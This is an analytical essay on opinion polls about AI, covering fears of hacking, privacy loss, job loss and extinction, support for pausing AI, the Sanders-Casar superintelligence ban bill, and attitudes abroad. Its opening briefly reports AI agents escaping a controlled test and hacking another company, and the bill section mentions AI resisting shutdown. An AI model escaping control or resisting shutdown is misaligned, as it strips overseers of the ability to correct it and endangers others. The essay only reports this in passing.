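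The first item on the list, "AI hacking secure computer systems", is ambiguous. A respondent might imagine a thief using a chatbot to break into a bank, which is misuse. She might also have heard that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test that summer and hacked into another company, which is much closer to loss of control. More respondents probably thought of misuse, because fear of it was widespread before that incident. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that in polling by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. But only 43% called it very likely.

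Which fear ranks highest depends partly on what a survey lists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how a probability panel expected AI to affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Privacy and data security ranked worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online followed at 61% negative, then jobs at 58% and the accuracy of online news and information at 51%. Annenberg asked about seven of the areas in February and March and the other six in June and July, and it warns against treating them as a ranking from a single survey. Privacy's lead is large enough to hold despite that caveat, and Pew found much the same in February, when 71% said AI would make their personal information less secure.

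Annenberg's summary, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, says that people are most negative about AI's effects on the areas closest to their own lives. This holds for privacy and children's safety but not for some other areas. Household utility costs affect people directly, yet 38% expected AI's effect on them to be negative, compared with 43% for American competition with China. Many people may not have linked AI to their bills in early spring, since 26% were unsure about utility costs.

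Neither extinction nor loss of control was among Annenberg's 13 areas, and ABC's report has no figure for privacy or children's safety. Combining the two lists into one ranking would be a mistake, because a "high risk" of something happening and a "negative impact" on something are different judgments. Across the two surveys, large majorities are worried about hacking, privacy and jobs, which people can easily picture from their own experience or that of someone they know.

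Fear about jobs can also be widespread without feeling personal. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Similarly, 29% of Annenberg's panel in early spring were worried about losing their job or some of their hours. The share is much higher when the question includes the whole household. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% feared that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work. A question about only a person's own job would miss, for example, a father with a secure job who worries about a son who has just finished college.

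### Loss of control under different descriptions

None of the five dangers in ABC's poll is exactly loss of control. Extinction is a different danger, because AI could escape human control without killing everyone, and misuse could also end in extinction. "People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI" describes dependence, like that of a driver who can no longer find his way without satellite navigation. The 62% who saw a high risk of this may not fear AI systems resisting correction.

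The closest match is a question in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults by the polling firm YouGov in mid-September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Loss of control ranked just behind misuse in this poll, whereas extinction ranked last in ABC's.

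Two things could explain the difference. Harm covers much more than extinction, and could include a self-driving system injuring a pedestrian. People also often worry about things they think are unlikely, so they may worry about AI without seeing a high risk. Americans seem to take the idea of AI acting on its own seriously, but far fewer of them see a high risk that it will lead to extinction.

The share of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity depends heavily on which answers a reporter adds together. In mid-September, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico about the chance of this happening. According to The Blaze, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze reported that more than half believed AI could wipe out humanity, which is correct if moderate risk is included (63%) but not if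 it is left out (37%).

The 37% is close to ABC's 33% and similar to the result of a survey earlier in the year that asked about likelihood. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Across these polls, between about a quarter and just over a third of Americans chose one of the more alarming answers.

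These numbers went from 27% in early summer to 37% in September and 33% in October, but the changes may not reflect a trend. The three polls differ in wording, sample and number of answer options, and any of these could produce a gap of several points. A temporary increase is plausible, though, because Public First did its interviews while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news.

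### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Democrats are generally more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies widely by danger. In ABC's poll it was 30 points on economic inequality, 16 on extinction and 13 on people losing the ability to decide for themselves. Inequality was a partisan subject long before AI, and people may be giving their usual answer to it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89% and 78%, so the parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry.

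In NBC's poll of 27 February to 3 March 2026, 20% of Democrats viewed AI positively and 56% negatively, compared with 26% and 48% of independents, according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted the results. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), however, independents were slightly more negative, with 64% viewing AI unfavourably compared with 61% of Democrats. Because the polls rank the two groups differently, their order is probably not worth interpreting.

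Who is in the White House may explain part of the gap between the parties. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The question measured confidence in government rather than fear of AI, but Democrats who doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively have a reason to rate its dangers higher.

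Adults under 30 used to be less negative about AI than the public as a whole, but are now more negative. In Gallup's surveys, the share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023, ten points below the national figure, to 47% in 2026, eight points above it. ABC's poll also found the young most negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

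The polls disagree about whether young adults are also the most worried about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials and 66% of baby boomers. But in a CBS survey in May, younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job losses (CBS News, 2026). Pew found under-30s about level with people aged 30 to 64, and Gallup found them below people aged 45 to 59, by 75% to 84%. Quinnipiac's result is probably an outlier, since the other three polls did not find young adults the most worried and its Generation Z subsample, drawn from a survey of 1,397 adults, is fairly small.

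Frequent users of AI think better of it than other people do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Because people tend to avoid products they distrust, this difference doesn't show that using AI makes people like it.

Young adults use AI more than older people but are more negative about it, which is a reason to doubt that use alone improves opinions. In Annenberg's survey, 15% of respondents under 30 had gone a month without using AI, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30% of the older group. Knowledge doesn't reliably reassure people either. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about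 it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

CBS found that views of AI in September divided more clearly by whether people expected AI to take jobs than by age or party. People who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This suggests that many Americans have one general attitude to AI and apply it to whichever danger a pollster mentions.

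### Settled belief or an effect of the list

If that is right, the 33% in ABC's poll who saw a high risk of extinction may include many people who had never considered the subject before Ipsos asked about it. It would be extraordinary if a third of American adults held a settled belief that AI could well end the human race.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Since 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 33% a high risk of extinction, at least 40% of adults must have rated hacking the higher risk. Respondents who simply agreed with every question would have rated both the same. Three pollsters also got fairly similar results with different questions. ABC's results came from a probability panel, and Pew found that few people on such panels click "yes" regardless of what they are asked.

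Americans' general view of AI is also reasonably stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the spring answers predicted the summer ones perfectly and 0 that they didn't help predict them. These opinions were almost as consistent as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66 and which they should be able to give without much thought.

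That result makes opinion look a little more settled than it is, because it rests on 1,089 people and leaves out about one in eight respondents. Those left out presumably gave no opinion in at least one of the surveys, and their views are the least likely to be settled. More importantly, Annenberg asked about AI's impact in general. Someone could say in every survey that AI will be bad for the country and still change their mind about extinction from one survey to the next.

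Other answers in ABC's poll suggest that firm belief in extinction is less common. Only 17% of adults called AI extremely bad for society, so at least 16%, or about half of those who saw a high risk of extinction, must have chosen a milder answer. It seems unlikely that many people who had thought seriously about human extinction would choose "somewhat bad", although some may have been thinking of AI's effects today when asked about society and of the distant future when asked about extinction.

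The Argument's survey tests more directly whether people who expect human extinction rank political issues differently. The survey found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and about 2% of all voters both thought so and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The figure was 6% among all voters, so it must be between 5% and 6% among the rest. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter saw AI as a priority.

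Someone who sincerely believes AI could cause extinction might still leave it off the list because she thinks extinction is a century away, or that no politician could prevent it, and so sees no point in voting on it. Jain thinks the danger is still too remote from people's own lives to move them, and compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer for it until the Supreme Court ended it. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a view because few people vote on it, but it is weaker evidence that the view is already firm, because Americans had been arguing about abortion for decades before the ruling.

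Politico's results give another reason for caution about the most extreme answer. Among both Trump's voters and his opponents' voters, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although the two groups differed by nine points on "significant risk". Careless or joking answers would be spread evenly between the parties, but so would sincere fears that cut across party lines. The pattern doesn't show which explanation is right, but 17% probably overstates how many Americans are convinced that AI will destroy humanity.

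Most of the 33% probably have a real and fairly lasting distrust of AI, which they express as fear of extinction when a pollster offers them that answer. A smaller group has probably thought about the danger and believes in it, but these polls cannot establish how large that group is. Annenberg could separate the two groups by adding a question on extinction to its survey, since people with a settled belief should give the same answer four months later.

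## Polls on slowing or pausing AI development

American pollsters began asking about a slowdown in 2023, after the first open letter calling for a pause. In a YouGov poll that August for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, 72% of voters said they preferred to slow AI development. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, includes the result in its list of surveys, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

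Most Americans still want AI to slow down, but their support for halting it depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But when the same voters were asked to choose between mandatory safety measures and a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, only 21% chose the ban.

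### From "too fast" to a ban

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from its probability panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

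Other polls that year had similar results. In February 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In March 57% told Blue Rose Research (2026) that it was moving too fast. The highest figure, 71%, comes from a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for The Economist between 9 and 11 May.

People who say AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. In Blue Rose's poll, 57% of respondents said the pace was too fast, while 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. At least 16% of respondents therefore thought AI was moving too fast without being pessimistic about it.

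In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other 32% were unsure or didn't answer. In a CBS News poll that same week, most people preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

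A temporary pause also gets majority support in some polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of adults favoured a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. The result was closer in a Public First poll for Politico in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing it.

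The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, commissioned a survey on a stricter condition, under which developers would stop until someone proved the technology safe. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Public Citizen reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on these terms and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by regulated development, but the overlap also shows that people were approving policies one at a time instead of choosing between them.

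In the same survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. About another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The two groups add up to 64%, coincidentally the same share that supported an immediate pause in response to a different question.

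A year later the firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, adds that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is nearly double the 30% who said "never" in 2025, but opposition probably didn't double. The 2025 poll had a separate answer for people who would accept superintelligence if it were proven safe, and most of them would presumably oppose building it if they could only choose between support and opposition.

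### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026 voters could react to an actual proposal for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September that they would introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled it on 23 September (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

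*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence.

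The ban's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could arguably cover products already on sale. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is narrower and requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

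Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposed temporary pause and permanent ban. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

This poll is good evidence that the general idea appeals to Republicans as well as Democrats, but weaker evidence of support for the bill itself. The firm published its results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill. The question also combined a two-year pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause had no good option. If the question left out the new agency and the 20-year prison sentences, 68% probably overstates support for the whole bill.

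### What undecided people do to the results

| Pollster and client | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, adults | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov for The Economist | May 2026, adults | Whether AI is advancing too fast | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
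| AP-NORC, from Labow and the Los Angeles Times | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos for Reuters, from The Straits Times | September 2026, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, 32% unsure or no answer |
| Public First for Politico, from Common Dreams | September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause the development of more advanced models, or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
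| Verasight | July to August 2025, 1,509 adults | "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" until regulations are stronger; support or oppose | 36% strongly and 31% somewhat favour, 11% somewhat and 5% strongly oppose, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, from Public Citizen | September to October 2025, 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe | 64% support |
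| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, from Mousicos | September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' or their clients' own, and the rest are paraphrases.

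Support for a pause in Verasight's poll was 12 points higher than support for slowing down in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but nearly twice as many people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, about 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported slowing down and 80% in Verasight's supported a pause. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence that a pause is the more popular idea.

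The Data for Progress poll found 68% support for a pause, the highest in the table, but the result looks different when undecided voters are excluded. Only 7% were undecided, and about 73% of the rest were in favour. Likely voters may have firmer views than other adults, and the permanent ban may have put some people off. Many people who are unsure may also oppose a pause when they have to choose.

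The questions about speed suggest something similar. AP-NORC's published answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody answered "not sure" or similar, compared with 16% in Pew's poll. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both, but AP-NORC found 8 points more for "about right" and 6 points more for "too slow". If opinion didn't change between February and September, nearly everyone who would have told Pew they were unsure gave AP-NORC one of these two less worried answers. Opinion may well have changed over those seven months, so a better test would be to offer "not sure" to a random half of one sample.

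In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, people who disliked a slowdown had to call it a bad thing, and only 13% did. Politico's poll gave respondents something to support on both sides, and 31% chose to continue developing AI. Many people who wouldn't call a slowdown bad apparently prefer to continue development when a question offers that as a policy.

### When safety rules are an alternative

AIPI's June survey is the best evidence of how much the alternative offered affects people's answers, because it described a ban the same way in two different choices. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until more research had proved them safe. This is very close to the pause in the FLI survey, though AIPI called it a "ban".

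Voters could also choose "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to take safety and security measures, including some to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Under "no regulation", only AI users would be responsible for illegal activity.

| Choice, with the more popular option first | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
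| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails. The same people answered both questions, so at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation (42% of all voters) did not choose it over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute concludes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an absence of rules.

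Many people seem to support a ban to express distrust of the companies involved, and to drop that support once they can choose rules instead. In AIPI's polling, a ban on local data centres had 57% support when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was to allow them with guardrails.

However, the guardrails option had an unfair advantage. It promised to keep AI from evading human control, which is the main aim of a pause, with no obvious drawback. AIPI notes in its own report that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. A fairer question would include a warning that the guardrails might fail. For a voter who mainly fears loss of control, the choice between a ban and guardrails should depend largely on how likely she thinks the guardrails are to work.

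It is also unclear which comparison matters more politically. Congress had passed no federal AI law by the end of October 2026, Mousicos reports, so in practice the alternative to a pause was closer to AIPI's "no regulation" than to its guardrails. Campaigners for a pause can fairly say that most voters prefer one to the present situation, but not that a pause is most voters' first choice.

A permanent end to AI is much less popular. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible given those benefits.

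### Agreement, introductions and costs

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may inflate some of these results. AIPI asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about controlling AI, and 82% to 86% agreed with each. When questions asked them to choose between government oversight and a lighter approach, 62% to 78% chose oversight. The statements and the choices covered different policies, so agreement bias may not explain the whole difference.

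One of the three statements was also leading and combined two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Among the voters polled, 84% agreed with it.

People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Public Citizen cites an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with AI's advancement. A person could sincerely believe both, but neither question shows which they consider more important. Agreement bias has limits, though. About half of the Wisconsin sample rejected the statement that creating AI would be wrong, even though the bias should have raised agreement with it.

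Before asking its question, Verasight told respondents that "some experts have proposed" a pause, without mentioning any experts who opposed one. This probably increased support, at least among people with no view of their own.

FLI's survey had a longer but more balanced introduction. Respondents read that superhuman AI could bring "enormous benefits" according to its supporters and "extreme risks" according to its critics. They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, a worrying prediction presented without a counterargument. But the survey also asked them to rate reasons for and against developing the technology. For expert-level AI, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to go ahead, while no more than 64% said any one risk was a good reason to stop. If people answered in the order Bryson Gillette presents the results, most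 backed a pause after considering the benefits.

Majority support for a ban can persist after people hear arguments on both sides. In a University of Maryland survey about lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without human control, respondents judged arguments for and against a treaty to ban them. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, but more found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74% finally supported the treaty. Support for a pause in AI development might not hold up as well, because superintelligence is harder to picture than such weapons.

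People probably find drawbacks harder to accept than arguments, as responses to Pew's question about war in Iraq suggest. A pause in AI development could also have drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or lost investment, but most polls on a pause don't mention any.

Slower progress is the drawback pollsters mention most often, and it doesn't seem to bother people much. In a Gallup poll, 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Demand Progress, a campaign group, cites a poll in which 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if progress slowed. Both questions mentioned slower progress, so the 23-point gap probably has more to do with the policies. People often argue about "more government oversight", but "data security" is very hard to oppose.

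### Competition with China

President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage. Voters don't seem to accept it when they have to choose between caution and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a December 2025 Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten wanted a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

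These results are limited evidence of support for a pause, because a "careful" approach need not stop development. A voter could choose it while believing that the United States could be careful and still win. In CBS's September poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the country must develop it faster than China. These answers are consistent only if China slows down too, or if people think America's lead is large enough to allow a delay.

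Americans care about their country's strategic position. When AIPI asked about priorities in June, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. The national-security option was also the more restrictive one. But a unilateral pause would mean choosing between caution and strategic advantage, so it would probably be less popular than the Fox and Reuters/Ipsos results suggest.

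AIPI came close to testing this when it asked voters about shared international safety standards, after telling them that opponents feared China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%. Every other kind of oversight that AIPI presented with arguments from both sides had more support. AIPI also told voters that opponents warned of foreign influence over American companies, so China may not have been the only reason for the lower support.

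A pollster could test how China's participation affects support for a pause by asking everyone about the same pause, but telling a random third of them that China would join it, another third that China would not, and the rest nothing about China. The difference between the first two groups would show how much support depends on an international agreement, which the Sanders-Casar bill would instruct the government to seek.

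### Sponsors and samples

Commissioned polls don't consistently find the most support for a pause. FLI's 64% is slightly below the 67% that Verasight found in a poll it paid for itself. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September 2026 poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in AP-NORC's independent poll that month.

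Sponsors seem to have more influence over which questions people are asked and how the answers are described. AIPI gave voters several chances to choose the kind of mandatory safety rules it supports, and in the most detailed version it promised that those rules would prevent the worst outcomes. Public Citizen introduces its list of polls by claiming that American voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Yet in the FLI survey on that list, only 17% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% would allow it once it was proven controllable and safe.

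The type of sample may explain why polls find different age patterns. The Los Angeles Times reports that under-30s were more concerned than people aged 60 and over in AP-NORC's poll. Fox, which randomly sampled from a list of registered voters, also found that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want a careful approach.

Unlike the AP-NORC and Fox polls, polls of online volunteers found that older people were more wary of AI than younger people. In AIPI's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of those aged 45 and over. Volunteer samples are least accurate for young adults, so the AP-NORC and Fox results are probably closer to the truth, and volunteer polls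 may understate young people's support for a slowdown.

### How firm the support is

The poll for Bores's organisation also asked voters what they cared about. AI came last of 13 issues, Gold reports, even though half of the same voters thought it was moving too fast. When so few people raise a subject themselves, pollsters may be recording opinions people formed on the spot.

However, the answers are too one-sided to be mostly guesswork. If people had chosen at random from Pew's four answers, each would have received about 25%, but 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". Many people had also heard about the debate by September, when 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, but even if only half of those people had followed it, about a third of adults would have known something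 about the debate.

People can have real opinions about issues they don't rank among the most important. Hardly anyone would name tap water safety as the country's most important problem, but most people would object strongly if their city stopped testing it. They don't mention it because they assume someone is handling it. Some supporters of a slowdown may feel the same about AI. Opinion can then change quickly if something goes wrong, as The Argument notes in discussing its own poll.

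That defence works better for a general wish for caution than for support for a particular policy. People have years of experience with tap water, but none with a pause on AI or its drawbacks. Many of AIPI's voters switched from the ban to guardrails once they had that option, which suggests that they firmly objected to the lack of rules but were much less sure what should replace it.

Probably between a fifth and a third of the public firmly supports a halt. In AIPI's survey, 21% preferred a ban to mandatory safety rules. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and in Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured a pause. These are different positions, so the range is only a rough guide. Firm opposition is far smaller, with only 5% strongly opposing the pause in Verasight's poll.

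Party loyalty could weaken this support more than any change in question wording. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, after Trump had publicly rejected calls for a slowdown, the gap was 22 points. The polls used different questions and kinds of sample, which could explain part of the increase. But the gap may also have widened because some Republicans had no strong view on AI and adopted Trump's.

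Neither party currently has a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. If Democrats made a pause a central promise, its supporters would have a party to vote for, but many Republicans might turn against the idea because Democrats were proposing it.

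## Surveys outside the United States

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries. The British are about as worried and, like Americans, rarely mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the most important issue facing their country. People in much of Asia are more hopeful.

### The most and least worried countries

In spring 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, a question it regularly asks Americans. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians of 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries, according to IT-Online, a South African news site.

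Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, as were about half in Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Koreans were the least concerned, followed by people in India, Israel, Nigeria, Turkey and Japan, according to The National (2025), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi. Israel had the largest share of people who were more excited than concerned, at 29%, while South Korea had 22% despite its low level of concern, according to Gondola, a site that carried the results.

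Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 50% said products and services using AI made them nervous. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. In Japan, 47% were excited and 31% were anxious, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that, on average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

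The largest of these studies, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, but 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, as The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports. People in emerging economies were the most trusting. Australians were the least likely to believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at 30%, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Separately, Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) tracks trust in particular AI brands in more than 40 countries.

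Australians also resemble Americans in their fears about AI and their views on its pace. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two thirds said AI was moving too fast, about the same share as in American polls. Their main worries were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The campaign, which wants stricter rules, says in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

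### The European Union and China

Opinion on AI varies widely within the European Union. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, while the share of people who were mainly excited was as large in Sweden as in South Korea. *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026) shows that in 2024 the Dutch were the least likely of 26 nationalities to say that AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks, at 36%. Pew also found that people were more likely to trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China.

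China ranked highest in the 2024 Ipsos results, with 83% seeing more benefits than drawbacks. This is weak evidence of how people in China feel about AI, because Ipsos interviews people online, which tends to leave out older and rural people, and some respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Benedict Vigers of Gallup says in Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) that people in highly democratic countries are more comfortable criticising their governments. China's government promotes AI, so criticising the technology could feel like criticising official policy.

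However, fear of speaking freely probably does not explain Asian enthusiasm for AI in general. Indonesians can criticise their government much more openly than Chinese people can, and they were also among the most excited about AI in a 30-country Ipsos survey.

### Why countries differ

One explanation is economic optimism. The countries most excited about AI in that 30-country survey, including Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help their economy, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Ipsos found that only 20% of people in New Zealand expected AI to improve the economy in 2026.

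This explanation is partly circular, because expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable view of AI. It would be stronger if people in the hopeful countries were also happy with their economies, but they don't seem to be. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that a median of 31% in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes Thailand and Malaysia, named the economy or the cost of food and shelter as their country's biggest problem, compared with 21% in high-income countries. People who are dissatisfied with their economy may have more to hope for from a new technology. National wealth doesn't fully explain the differences either, since South Korea, Israel and Japan are rich and fairly unworried, while Brazil is poorer and among the most worried.

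Trust in government could explain some of the differences in how worried people are about AI. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that many adults in India, Indonesia and Israel trusted their own country to regulate AI. Adults in India and Israel were also among the least worried in the survey. Most Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate AI, and they are among the most worried. But low worry could instead lead to trust, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to doubt the regulator.

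Familiarity with AI poorly explains national differences in concern. Awareness was high in both Japan and the United States, but Japan is near the low end of the scale on concern and the United States is near the high end. In India, awareness was low and people worry as little as they do in Japan. Familiarity is more closely linked to concern within countries, where Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned.

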